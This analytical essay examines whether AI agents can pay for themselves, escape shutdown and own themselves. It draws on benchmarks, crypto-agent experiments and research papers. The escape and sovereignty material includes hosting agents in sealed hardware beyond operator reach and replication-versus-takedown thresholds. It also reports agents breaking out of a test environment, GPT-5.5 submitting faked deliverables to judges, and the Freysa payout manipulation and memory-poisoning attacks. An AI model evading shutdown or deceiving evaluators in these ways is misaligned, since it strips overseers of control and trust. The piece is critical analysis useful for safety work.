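To sell to strangers, an agent must find customers and do the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do such work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, such as 3D models, architectural designs and data analyses. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

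When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cited that figure in April 2026 as evidence that agents were not ready to support themselves, but it is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 15.8% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, more than six times the original best. Early reports gave 16.1% because they covered only the 218 projects run before US export controls interrupted the test.

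The index also allows a rough check of the break-even condition. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 together, or $600 each. (Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a slightly higher mean, $632.60.) 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and the other models up to $50. Multiplying the pass rate by $600 gives the average pay per attempt:

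| Model | Projects passed | Average pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

If every attempt used its full budget, Opus 4.8 would just break even and the others would lose money. The real costs were probably lower, since some attempts must have ended early. But the pay may be overstated. The median project cost $200, and if agents succeed mostly on the cheap ones, average pay would fall by about two-thirds. The index also leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, and it doesn't count the cost of finding a client.

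An agent could improve these odds by attempting only jobs it is good at and delivering only work that will pass, but to do that it needs to judge its own work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model.

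Simple work in bulk may pay sooner. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or about $29 a day and ten cents a post. That could have covered the costs of OpenLife's agents. But one good week does not show that a platform will keep paying for mass-produced posts, and Qu and colleagues do not give the agent's costs. They also note that no benchmark measures revenue and operating cost together, which is necessary to test the break-even condition.

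### Which money makes an agent less dependent

Money reaches an agent in four ways, and they differ in who can turn off the supply.

| Kind of money | Example | Who can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for work | sami's $5 book | Customers |
| Token sales and trading fees | Spore.fun's agents | Traders |
| Gifts | Tips to Fortune Cat's address | Donors |
| Subsidy | OpenLife's $15 a day | The operator, or the company that supplies the computing |

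A subsidy does not reduce the operator's power to cut funding. Any of the other three can weaken that power if the money comes from someone other than the operator. Token income can do this quickly, but it tends to dry up when the token's price falls, as the prices of most agent tokens have. Gifts depend on sympathy. In 2025 agents in AI Village, a public project in which several models work towards shared goals, raised $2,000 for charity, but those donors had not agreed to pay for a server.

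Revenue for work is the most promising of the four because customers get something in return and have a reason to come back. However, the sales on record are of writing about being an AI. In September 2026 the podcast host Conor Bronsdon paid an agent called Sarah Kelly $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent, and another $3 for a longer version (Bronsdon, 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*). The agent ran on iLands, a platform where agents take commissions to pay for the credits they use. The book that sami sold was about living as an AI, and Fortune Cat asked for tips on an article about surviving as one.

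These buyers paid partly for the novelty of the seller. Eight dollars could cover days or weeks of running costs, which the article put at a few hundred to a few thousand credits a day, at about a thousand credits to the dollar. But people will buy only so many such memoirs, and each new one makes the next less interesting. An agent that supported itself by making spreadsheets would be better evidence that agents can pay for themselves, because its customers would want the spreadsheets even if they didn't know who had made them.

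According to the article, the agent's income came first from gifts, then from paid tasks within the platform, and only later from an outside customer. When an iLands agent runs out of credits, the platform suspends it until more come in, a state it calls Deep Rest. The agent's memory stays intact. This rule is milder than the Automaton's, but the platform holds the files, so the agent's return also depends on iLands staying in business.

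Even an agent with plenty of customers may not control the money it earns. Qu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for agents that copy themselves. If all copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer profits from their work and can halt them by withdrawing the balance, even though the agents earned it. If each copy has a private wallet and passes on part of its surplus, the developer collects a kind of tax but cannot touch the working funds. If each copy keeps everything, the developer can neither profit from the copies nor cut off their funding. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, because developers need a reason to build such agents.

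## Who can stop the agent

An agent that earns enough to cover its bills still runs on somebody's computer. If the computer's owner turns it off, the agent stops, no matter how much money its wallet holds. An operator who wants to give up the power to stop an agent must put the agent beyond their own reach, and that power then usually passes to whoever hosts it.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues attribute part of the confusion about independent agents to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for the ability to act on perception and learning (intelligence autonomy), while blockchain developers use it for resistance to tampering and shutdown (execution autonomy).

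A program can have either kind of autonomy without the other. The self-copying contracts that sold their own pictures had hardly any intelligence autonomy, but no one person can shut down a contract on a public blockchain unless its author made that possible. Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, haggled with customers in ways nobody had scripted, but Anthropic could have turned it off at any time.

A wallet only lets an agent make automated payments, and those don't require a blockchain. Stripe and Mastercard, for example, are working on ways for agents to spend ordinary money, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025).

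Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) take a more favorable view of wallets in *Trustless Autonomy*, writing that agents can "achieve self-sovereignty through ownership of cryptowallet private keys". But they mean agents running on tamper-resistant systems such as TEEs, and those systems, rather than the wallet, provide the protection.

### What a running agent depends on

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | What the agent loses |
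|---|---|---|
| A host, the computer it runs on | The operator, the hosting company or the machine's owner | Everything, until someone restarts it elsewhere |
| A language model | The company that serves the model, by closing the account or retiring the model | Its ability to make decisions, until it has another model |
| A social media account | The platform | Its audience, and often its customers |
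| A domain name | The registrar that sold the name, or the registry that manages its ending, such as .com | Its website, and any email under that name |
| A blockchain | No single party, though the issuer of a token such as USDC can freeze it | The use of its money |

A host can also interfere without switching the agent off for good. Allen and colleagues describe an attack in which the person running a TEE interrupts the program and restarts it from an older saved state, erasing everything the agent has stored in memory since then. That person could also send the restarted program different messages from those the original received, splitting the agent's history in two. Researchers have designed defences in which several machines jointly track the latest state. A public blockchain can help, but the survey cites research that found such designs often flawed.

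The blockchain is the hardest of the five to take away. Bitcoin has had no major outage in well over a decade, although some other blockchains have failed repeatedly. Even so, the people who run a network can act together to stop a contract. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. Stopping that contract in 2016 required a disputed change to the rules of the whole network.

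### Infrastructural sovereignty

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". An agent's sovereignty depends on where it runs. A program on an ordinary cloud service has none, but the same program gains some when it runs in a TEE on a network of independently owned machines.

Infrastructural hardness is the degree to which an agent is protected from being stopped. It rises with the number and spread of the computers that run the agent's program. It also depends on who holds the keys, whether anyone acting alone can change the code or rules, and whether the agent can afford to keep running if one supplier drops it.

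The important word in the definition is "unilateral". If an agent could move freely among machines with a thousand different owners, any owner could refuse to run it, but they could end it only by acting together. "Nobody can stop it" therefore means that stopping it would take cooperation, which may be very hard to arrange or merely tedious.

Hu and Rong argue that the people at each layer of such a system couldn't obey an order to stop the agent. The owner of a machine cannot see what a TEE on it is doing (but can still turn the machine off), and the chip's manufacturer cannot look inside remotely. They add that a validator, one of the computers that confirm a blockchain's transactions, would break the rules by refusing particular transactions. This last claim is too strong, at least for Ethereum, where validators may leave a transaction out of the blocks they propose. Many did so after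 the 2022 US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of coins. The transactions usually went through later, when a validator that didn't exclude them proposed a block.

### Spore.fun against the list

Hu and Rong rate Truth Terminal as only partly sovereign because X could suspend its account. They call Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents sold tokens to reproduce, "near-maximally sovereign" and write that even its developers could not terminate an agent after launch. But according to the record of the experiment, the developers kept a switch that could shut down any agent, so they could still stop the agents unless they later removed it.

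The agents also depended on Phala's network to run, and Phala's team had created the experiment, so the hosts had ties to the operators. If the network would restart an agent on another machine, a single machine owner had less power over it than an ordinary hosting company would. If the agents rented their language model from an outside company, as TEE_HEE did, that company could also have refused to serve them.

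X could have suspended the agents' accounts. The agents would have kept their coins but lost access to the buyers whose money paid the rent. They didn't need a domain name because they sold tokens through Pump.fun rather than their own website. No one could close their Solana addresses.

The original agent's descendants all stopped running anyway, presumably because too few people bought their tokens. The sealed hardware had no effect on sales, and an agent can fail for lack of customers even if no host can shut it down.

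### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation, and that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running. It must work without real-time oversight, cover its own costs, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt when conditions change. They expect agents to progress to this point through four levels.

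| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it | Nearest project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with money and accounts that a sponsor supplies | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials | Claudius; OpenLife's six agents |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds and earn at least what it costs | Shutting down its one host or account | The original Spore.fun agent, if its income covered its rent |
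| 3. Replication-persistent | Replace lost copies of itself faster than people remove them | Many hosts acting together, or a shortage of money | None |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code as conditions change | More than any single authority can do | None |

The condition for Level 3 compares two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

A family of agent copies shrinks when people shut copies down faster than new working ones appear. If it starts with ten copies, loses four a week and gains three, it is gone in ten weeks. Each copy also costs money to run, so a family that cannot break even loses more money as it grows. Copies on ten different hosts may all rent the same model, and the model's provider can then stop them all at once.

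Conway Research designed the Automaton to pay for itself, copy itself and edit its own code, which would meet most of Level 4. But no published account shows one breaking even, so on the evidence it belongs on Level 1. Spore.fun's agents reproduced, which seems to fit Level 3, but their offspring died faster than new ones appeared.

TEE_HEE's level doesn't show who controlled its money. It is at Level 1 because it earned nothing, but for a week no human could spend its ether if the hardware and code worked as intended. Even Level 4 doesn't mean an agent owns itself. Qu and colleagues only analyze agents that keep pursuing a goal the developer chose, such as making money, and the developer may also share in the proceeds. An agent they call fully self-sovereign could therefore be impossible to stop and still work for its developer.

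### Why a full case may or may not come soon

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They call Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and similar projects limited because most rely on one source of income, usually a memecoin, that a platform could cut off by changing its policies. *Toward Web 4.0* likewise lists self-sustaining agents with tokens among the emptiest parts of its map of the field.

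They nevertheless call such agents a "near-term possibility", mainly because components such as wallets, services that accept cryptocurrency, and agents that can do some paid work already exist separately. Costs are also falling. They cite MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese language model that its maker says can run for about a dollar an hour. An agent would not need to be good at everything, either, because one profitable niche, or an occasional profitable season, could pay for the rest.

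Developers have a commercial reason to build such agents even though they would lose some control. Platforms ban accounts and change their terms, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer source of income. Others might release one as an experiment and walk away, much as Bitcoin's inventor did. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments could make such agents rarer but not impossible, since some hosts or countries would always be less strict.

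The same paper gives good reasons for doubt. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake early in a long job can spoil everything after it. An agent that rewrites its own memory or instructions may also lose abilities it had. Both problems get worse the longer an agent runs unattended, and a self-sovereign agent would have to run unattended for long periods.

The cost argument looks weaker when compared with actual earnings. A dollar an hour is $24 a day, more than the $15 allowance that OpenLife's agents received. The agent sami made one $5 sale in its first 85 days. Qu and colleagues show in their replies that nothing rules out a self-sovereign agent, but calling one "near-term" requires evidence on profits and reliability over long periods, which they say is scarce.

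### Warnings about unstoppable agents

In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They are concerned partly about agents' skills, since Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown software flaws by itself, and partly about agents' goals. Training rewards rarely capture exactly what developers want, and an agent with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

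Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for income may drift into spam or fraud if crime pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think training agents to respect the law would reduce this risk but not remove it.

*On the loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. Its example of rogue agents is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without human approval. They were never sovereign, because the model stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have cut the power as a last resort. The author expects truly sovereign agents to arrive eventually, and reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them deliberately.

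The best technical reply to these warnings is that agents still find it hard to copy themselves to outside computers. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the separate steps but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. They also cite work in which models copied themselves within a single machine. Models are improving quickly, so the failures show only what models could do when they were tested. According to Hyperdimensional, the leading systems may already have the required abilities.

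Running costs are a more lasting obstacle. Unlike a computer virus, a large language model needs expensive hardware for every copy. According to Hyperdimensional, this is the only limit on copying built into the technology. The essay also predicts that agents competing for online piecework will drive prices down until the pay barely covers their costs, and it leaves open whether there will be a handful of self-sovereign agents or vast numbers. This uncertainty weakens the word "inevitable", because a few struggling agents would be a far smaller problem than the swarms the essay imagines.

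Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would push law-abiding agents into crime, as drug prohibition did with the drug trade. It proposes permanent identifiers for agents, including those with no human behind them, so that businesses could refuse to deal with known criminals and the authorities could freeze their assets.

Allen and colleagues point out that reputation offers limited protection because an agent gets a bad name only after it has done harm. They suggest setting spending caps in advance and using circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly jumps. But someone who wants to release an unstoppable agent will leave such limits out, so they would have to come from services the agent uses, such as a wallet company or a stablecoin issuer.

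Pressure on the people an agent depends on can work without anyone reaching the agent itself. Hu and Rong note that even a sovereign agent needs people to buy its tokens and rent it computers. An agent can avoid a stablecoin freeze by holding ether instead, but ether's price fluctuates, and most services that sell to agents expect stablecoins.

### Agents that outlive their operators

An agent could also become hard to stop because the only person who knew how to stop it has died. Hu and Fangting explore this possibility in a fictional technical standard for Ethereum, dated 20 February 2035, which requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. They tested the idea by playing both its designers and its attackers, with language models as partners.

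In a hypothetical example, an agent pays its own costs and sends its owner the surplus every Friday. When the owner dies, the agent goes on trading, because a blockchain records signatures, and a dead owner's account looks the same as an inactive one. Under the standard, once a registry reports the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner.

Attackers then bribe the registry to declare a living woman dead and take her agents. A contract that hands over valuable property when a named person dies also gives whoever would receive it a motive to kill that person. The designers respond with more witnesses and waiting periods, which bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to replace. Finally, an agent pays people to pass the identity checks for it and inherits itself through a fictitious human heir.

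The exercise is an argument told as a story, with no evidence of how often any of this would happen. Its best point is that a rule requiring a human owner is only as reliable as the test for whether someone is human. Such a rule also applies only to those who adopt it.

Hu and Fangting also write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but "only go bankrupt", and that anyone who sends it money can revive it, even decades later. This is true of a smart contract, whose code stays on the blockchain. But a language model agent on a rented server can easily be lost for good when it runs out of money, because the hosting company will eventually delete its files and the model it used may no longer be available.

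### Self-owning or abandoned?

Hu and Rong borrow the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a right that others recognise, and control, which someone may have through force or technical means alone. Resistance to shutdown is a kind of control, and they do not claim that it gives an agent any right to continue. Some computer worms have kept spreading for years after their authors lost interest, but it would be odd to say that the worms own themselves.

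The ability to stop someone does not amount to owning them. A government can imprison a person, and a murderer can kill one, without owning them. If nobody can stop an agent, its operator has lost one practical power over it. This matters a great deal for safety, but it does not give the agent any rights.

Hu and Fangting have a better word for such an agent, "feral", which describes a domesticated animal that now lives without an owner. Owners are legally responsible for their domestic animals, while wild animals belong to whoever captures them, as in Roman law. Feral animals fall in between, and lawmakers decide case by case how to treat them. The United States protects its wild horses by statute, while people treat feral pigs as pests.

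If the rule of capture applied to feral agents, people would compete for their keys, and whoever got an agent's keys would own it. A key sealed in a TEE might make capture impossible. Only human lawmakers could give agents legal protection like that of the horses, as they did for the Whanganui River. Until then, an agent that has outlasted its operator is abandoned property at best, and who should pay for the harm it does is a separate legal problem.

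Hu and Fangting suggest that a feral agent would eventually develop its own purposes, as its memory fills up and the market rewards whatever brings in money. But a market can change what an agent does without the agent choosing anything, just as natural selection shapes pigeons. Until the agent developed its own purposes, it would still be following a dead person's instructions.

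## Who decides what the agent does

Whoever steers an agent decides where its money goes, even if someone else holds its private key. Sealing the key in a TEE doesn't protect the money if somebody persuades the agent to pay them.

### What a model reads before it acts

A language model normally stays the same while an agent is working. Before each step, the agent's software assembles one long text, and the model generates the next action from it. Special markers usually separate the operator's instructions from outside messages, and companies train models to give the operator's instructions priority. Models mostly do, but nothing guarantees it, and a persuasive message sometimes gets a model to follow it instead of the operator.

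Anyone who can add to this text, or change the model or software that processes it, can influence the agent.

| Channel | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The values and habits built into the model | The company that made the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads at every step | The operator |
| Starting goal | The task that sets the agent going | The operator, or a parent agent |
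| Memory files | Notes on past events | The agent, anyone with access to the files and, indirectly, anyone who talks to the agent |
| Software updates | New code, tools or a new model | Whoever can approve an update |
| Messages | Posts, emails and web pages that the agent reads | Anybody |

An agent learns from experience only through its memory files. Hu and colleagues note that when something goes wrong, a record of it goes into memory but the model doesn't change. People can therefore change what an agent remembers by changing what it reads. A developer told the researchers that this happened to an agent in Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents sold tokens to reproduce. Attackers flooded the agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it treated that token as its own.

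Updates are a less visible way to control an agent. The same developer's company runs agents in TEEs and offers several ways to approve changes, including a single key, a group of keys or a vote by token holders. If one person holds the single key, that person can rewrite the agent's prompt even if nobody can open its wallet.

Mao and colleagues rank financial agents by how much humans leave to them. At Level 0 an agent only gives advice. At Level 1 it makes the kinds of transactions that humans approved beforehand, and at Level 2 it acts within a policy while humans review its work periodically. At Level 3, which they call fully autonomous, nobody approves individual transactions, but humans still set the goals and constraints. The scale has no level at which the agent sets its own goals.

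### The Automaton's constitution

Conway Research gives every automaton, an agent meant to pay its own bills, a "constitution" of three laws in order of priority. The first forbids it to harm or deceive people, steal, or break into other systems, and requires it to do nothing when unsure whether an action would cause harm. The second requires it to earn its living through honest work and to "accept death" rather than break the first. The third forbids it to misrepresent itself but lets it withhold its reasoning, strategy and prompt from people who might manipulate it.

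The constitution also ranks people. The creator has "full audit rights", while the automaton owes strangers nothing and must not comply with untrusted requests that compromise its integrity. The constitution gives no matching warning about the creator. Its law against harm does limit what a creator can order, since an automaton that obeyed the law would refuse to commit fraud for anyone, but Conway Research wrote that law.

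The documentation describes the laws as immutable. An automaton can edit its own source code but not the files that contain the laws, and it passes those files on to its copies. Conway Research can amend the constitution, and because the software is open source, anyone can copy it, rewrite the laws and start an automaton under the new ones. A creator who runs an automaton on their own computer can presumably edit the files later too.

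The model an automaton runs on may also have a constitution of its own. Conway's service offers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among other models. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic used a statement of Claude's core values in training and has since published it. The statement is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. When an automaton's credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, which may come from a company with other ideas about how a model should behave, so the automaton's character could change too.

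An automaton describes itself in a file called SOUL.md. When it writes the first version, it has little to draw on besides the model's training, the constitution and the genesis prompt, which a human wrote for the first automaton in any family. In later versions it can also draw on experience. One could test how much experience adds by starting ten automatons with the same genesis prompt, giving them different jobs and comparing their SOUL.md files after a month.

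An agent that follows an order to be independent is still following an order. It may still become independent, as some grown children do when their parents tell them to make up their own minds. An instruction like this means something if the person who gave it can no longer change it. Parents can't take theirs back, but the OpenLife researchers, who told their six agents that they were artificial life, could have restored the old instructions the next morning.

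### Freysa's one rule

On 22 November 2024, developers launched Freysa, an agent that controlled a prize fund and had one rule, never to pay it out. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message and try to persuade it to release the money. Its instructions included the sentence "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances."

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them, known as p0pular.eth, won $47,316.05. Some players posed as security auditors, and others appealed to trust between humans and machines. The winner misled the model about what its payout command was for, then gave it an innocent-looking reason to use the command, without challenging the rule. As far as the model's text showed, it was not breaking the rule.

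The published figures don't quite fit together. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, so message number n cost:

10 × 1.0078^(n−1) dollars

The 482nd message should have cost about $420, but The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the final price as $449.22. All 482 messages should have cost about $53,000. The 70% that went into the prize would be about $37,000, but the winner received some $10,000 more. Players paid in ether, and a 7% rise in its price during the week would explain the final fee but still leave more than $7,000 of the prize unexplained. Perhaps the developers put in some money at the start.

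It is also unclear where the other 30% went. Bitcoinist reports that the developers took it. In an email interview with The Block, Freysa replied that half of it went back to players and half to future games. The developers relayed all of Freysa's replies in that interview.

Players also won the next two games, taking $12,920.08 and $20,843.04. In the third game they had to get Freysa to say "I love you", and its instructions were secret at first. Freysa explained in an interview, "I discovered the vital importance of keeping my directive private." The developers ran the game and relayed the interview, so this quote is poor evidence that the agent itself decided to keep the instructions secret.

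Freysa was a game, and the players' fees covered the loss, but it shows the weakness of a rule that exists only in a prompt. A spending limit in the wallet's code would have blocked the payment however the model understood it.

### The theft from AIXBT

The thief who robbed AIXBT, an agent that posts trading tips, seems to have used the operators' own controls. According to the AI Incident Database's entry *RXBT*, an attacker reportedly got into AIXBT's dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) rounds the loss to 55 ether and $100,000.

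The Block quoted 0rxbt, who maintains AIXBT, as saying that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation", but the same article suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through social media posts. 0rxbt knew the system but also had a reason to prefer the explanation that someone had breached the dashboard, because a stolen password does less harm than gullibility to an agent that sells its judgment. There was no detailed technical report when the article came out.

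If the dashboard story is right, the attacker didn't need to persuade anyone, because the agent got its orders through its operators' channel and treated them as genuine. The team responded by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and migrating the keys. People who can move an agent's keys can presumably also spend its money.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistake

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL and the goal of turning the money into $1 million. Strangers soon launched a memecoin in its name, and ForkLog reports that they sent the agent 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet.

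Two days later a user called "treasure David" asked the agent on X for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52.439 million tokens, its entire holding of the coin. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* and ForkLog both put the gift at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts it at roughly $441,000. MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) reports that the price rose by nearly 190% after the incident, so the two figures may reflect prices at different times. Both are paper values. The recipient sold some of the tokens for a profit of about $40,000.

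The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the mistake to a crash. The agent restarted with its wallet files intact but a memory file missing, so it had no record of its balance and mistook everything in the wallet for tokens it had just bought. Presumably it meant to pass on a small purchase, but it gave the man about a thousand times what he had asked for.

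Some users suspected a publicity stunt, according to MEXC. A famous blunder would attract traders, whose fees would go to the agent's wallet, but this motive isn't evidence that the blunder was staged.

### Why people build agents they can't steer

Hu and colleagues asked people who build such agents why they want to remove human control. They interviewed 13 people, most of them developers or founders at blockchain companies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analyzed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit about agents on Ethereum.

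Their main reason was distrust of other people. One developer said, "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said traders trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no founder can sell a large holding and crash the price. Others wanted agents to carry out a group's decisions without bribery or favoritism. The creator of a social app said an agent keeps executing the policy as people come and go, and nobody has to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

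Buyers have reason to fear the founder in a market where insiders often profit at their expense. But a sealed key protects them only from the founder. Lobstar Wilde held 5% of a token's supply, and a sad story and a crash were enough for the tokens to reach a stranger, who began selling them.

The interviewees knew about this problem, and Hu and colleagues treat it as a dilemma. Language models make mistakes and strangers can manipulate them, so somebody should be able to step in. But a developer who can stop a misbehaving agent can also stop one that is behaving well, so users have to trust the developer again. One interviewee said that a kill switch is hard to put inside a TEE unless the developer plans for it from the start.

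Several builders had settled on a compromise. Spore.fun's switch shuts down an agent when its token's market value falls for two weeks. That trigger measures popularity, so an agent could defraud people as long as its token kept rising. Other interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that must sign every upgrade. These arrangements still let people instruct the agent, though a committee is harder to corrupt than one person.

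Accountability was also a problem. A developer at a gaming studio said that agents cannot be punished or rewarded like human players, and a founder observed that they have no body to feel pain. Hu and colleagues ask whether the original developer, the owners of the machines it runs on, the token holders, or nobody should answer for harm an agent causes. One developer whose agent had inspired a stranger's token said, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". If responsibility follows control, builders have a reason to give up control as fast as possible.

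The study is small, and the researchers found many participants through earlier ones, so the participants may share friends and opinions. Most also had something to sell. The interviews are good evidence of why people build these agents but weak evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

### Can an agent own itself if others wrote its goals?

One argument holds that an agent cannot own itself, however much money or hardware it has. Self-ownership, as philosophers use the term, includes the right to decide what one does. An agent pursues goals that other people put into its training, its prompt and its starting task. If something only pursues other people's goals, the argument goes, it carries out their decisions and makes none of its own.

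Qu and colleagues support the claim about goals, at least for today's agents, which they describe as programs that users launch to pursue goals the users specify. They expect the operation of a fully self-sovereign agent to become "decoupled from the developer intent". But the process they describe only improves the agent's methods. The agent watches its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change, tests it and reverses it if the results get worse. The standard for "worse" has to be set before the process starts, so an agent could replace all of its trading code and still be trading because its developer wanted money.

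Humans don't choose their starting goals either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and our parents and teachers gave us a language and most of our morals. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can become one and still own herself. If getting goals from outside ruled out self-ownership, nobody would own themselves.

Parents have intentions too, so pointing out that an operator has intentions and evolution doesn't won't save the argument. I don't see how the argument can work while it depends on who first set the goals.

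A better version of the question is who can rewrite the goals now. The doctor can leave medicine, and her parents cannot directly restore her ambition, whereas an operator can restore an agent's old prompt in seconds. By this standard, an agent does not own itself while somebody else can edit its prompt, memory or code at will, and the comparison with human upbringing does not change that.

To decide what it does, an agent would need more than protection from other people changing its goals. It would also have to be able to change those goals itself, and to do so for reasons. If somebody welds a thermostat's dial at 20 degrees, nobody can change the setting, but the thermostat hasn't chosen it. TEE_HEE, the agent with the sealed wallet, had some of the protection, since for a week its makers could not alter its program. The Automaton has some of the ability to change itself, since it can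 edit its own code, but neither project showed both.

### What would count as the agent's own choice

An agent that does something no human asked for isn't necessarily deciding for itself. Pash wanted a million dollars and treasure David wanted 4 SOL, so nobody had asked Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens. But a person who gives away their savings after misreading a bank statement hasn't chosen to be generous. Refusing an order isn't enough either. A model that won't commit fraud for its operator may be applying the values of the company that trained it, in which case the refusal still comes from human choices.

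Researchers could learn more from experiments that start twenty copies of an agent and vary one channel of influence at a time. If copies declare their independence when their prompts describe a free being, but not when their prompts describe an assistant, the declaration comes from the prompt. A preference that appears under every prompt probably comes from training.

The interesting result would be a goal that one copy developed through its own work and that could not be predicted from its prompt, training or the messages it received. The agent should keep the goal when strangers argue against it and give something up to pursue it, but it should also respond to reasons. Suppose an agent spent months translating a forgotten poet's letters, turned down better-paid work to do it, and stopped when it found that somebody had already published a translation. That would look a lot like how people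 develop interests. To rule out a hidden instruction, outsiders would need the full record of prompts, memory files and messages, and an attestation that nobody had changed the program.

Nobody asks humans to pass such tests, but an agent, unlike a human, nearly always has a file of instructions that might explain its behavior better.

Adam and Eve, the two Spore.fun agents with identical genomes and opposite views on human contributions, came closest. But they were a single pair, and language models choose their words partly at random, so the disagreement may have been chance. Because the developer turned both positions into fixed rules, the experiment could not show whether either view would have lasted.

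## The company with no members

An operator could give up an agent's key, server and prompt and still legally own the agent. A court would not accept a program as an owner, because programs are not legal persons. Companies are legal persons, so legal scholars have asked whether a company could own an agent without anyone owning the company.

Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no owners in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons and Organizations*. According to Bayern, who took up the idea in a 2014 essay, Dan-Cohen thought of the modern corporation as "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence" and pictured it buying back all its own shares.

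Suppose a company has been buying back its own shares and only one shareholder is left. It has $200,000 in cash and machines worth $1 million, all of which she already owns through her share. If the company spends its cash on that share, she gets $200,000 that she could have paid herself anyway, and she loses the machines. A company can therefore become ownerless only if its last owner is willing to give up the remaining assets for nothing.

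Dan-Cohen's company would also still need people to run it. Under Delaware's corporation statute, shares that a company holds in itself carry no vote, so nobody could elect new directors, and the old ones would presumably stay in charge. Replacing them with a program is easier in a more flexible kind of company.

### What an LLC is

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company with few fixed rules about who runs it. Like a corporation, it is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. Its owners are called members. They don't owe the company's debts just for being members, but they are liable for harm they cause themselves.

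To form an LLC, somebody files a short certificate with a state government, giving details such as the company's name, its address and a local agent who accepts legal papers for it. The company's internal rules are in its operating agreement, a private contract that nobody has to file. The company can pursue any lawful purpose, with or without profit, and can last forever.

In a traditional corporation, the shareholders elect directors every year and the directors appoint people to run the business. The members of an LLC can instead run the company themselves, appoint managers or invent another structure. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a short post from 2019, Bayern notes that an LLC could copy the structure of the United States government, with a two-chamber legislature, an executive and judges for internal disputes.

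### Handing the decisions to software

An ordinary contract can make a duty depend on an outside fact. A house buyer, for example, may have to complete the purchase only if the inspection satisfies him. That duty could instead depend on the output of a program that combines inspection data. Companies already pay some owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail.

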